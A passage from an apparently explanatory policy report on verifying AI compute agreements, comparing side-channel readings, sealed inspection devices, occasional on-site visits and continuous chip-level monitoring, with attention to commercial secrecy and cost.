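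Commercial secrecy is a serious concern because the readings that identify training can also reveal details of a model. *Energon* (2025) describes experiments in which a data-center chip's power use differed visibly with the size of the model it was running. Gargiulo and Kulp report that other researchers have used magnetic readings to recover a model's structure. Dust sampling at enrichment plants raises a similar concern, but sensitive AI data may be worth more to a competitor.

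To protect such secrets, an inspector's device could analyze the readings inside a sealed box and report only whether it had found training. Operators could also remove a server's storage and take the rest of the machine to a neutral site for inspection, as Shavit suggests. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing governments or companies to expose their secrets. The operator would still have to trust that a sealed device sent out nothing else, and the inspector would have to trust that the operator had not altered it.

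### Occasional visits or continuous monitoring?

Unlike a remote monitor, inspectors on site can confirm that chips exist, find unexplained server rooms, examine hardware for tampering and talk to staff. Their findings can be fairly objective. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and argues that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they occur. Chip counts and power readings would provide independent measurements of the hardware but would not show whether a model was dangerous.

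Visits also seem affordable. Even under cautious assumptions, Baker expected their direct costs to be lower than those of nuclear inspections or broadly similar. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 nuclear inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates at the time put the number of large data centers worldwide at 100 to 1,000, and only some of them had advanced AI chips.

A visit can deter violations even if it is unlikely to catch one. A developer that must pause or disguise a run whenever inspectors might come loses time and computing power. Frequent unannounced visits would increase these losses, because the developer could not pause only on inspection days.

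The case for continuous monitoring is stronger when the aim is to detect forbidden training. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to find past training runs. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that current probes would probably have to stay in place. Kimpson's detector found hidden training within seconds, but only because it was already running when the training began. Baker and colleagues see inspections, cameras and readings used to classify workloads only as supplements to stronger methods, such as chip security features and devices that record data passing between chips.

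Continuous monitoring is not ready either. Baker and colleagues note that many of the technologies have not been built or stress-tested. Precise measurements might require a sensor for every chip, and Nvidia alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. A government might also be more reluctant to accept foreign equipment that records its data centers all year than to admit inspectors for a day.

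Short inspections work best alongside permanent meters and chip logs, which would record activity between visits. During visits, inspectors would check the seals on the monitoring equipment, compare randomly chosen chips with their logs and look for unmetered machines. If an agreement allowed only the visits, inspectors could verify the number of chips reasonably well but would have little evidence of what those chips had done since the last visit.
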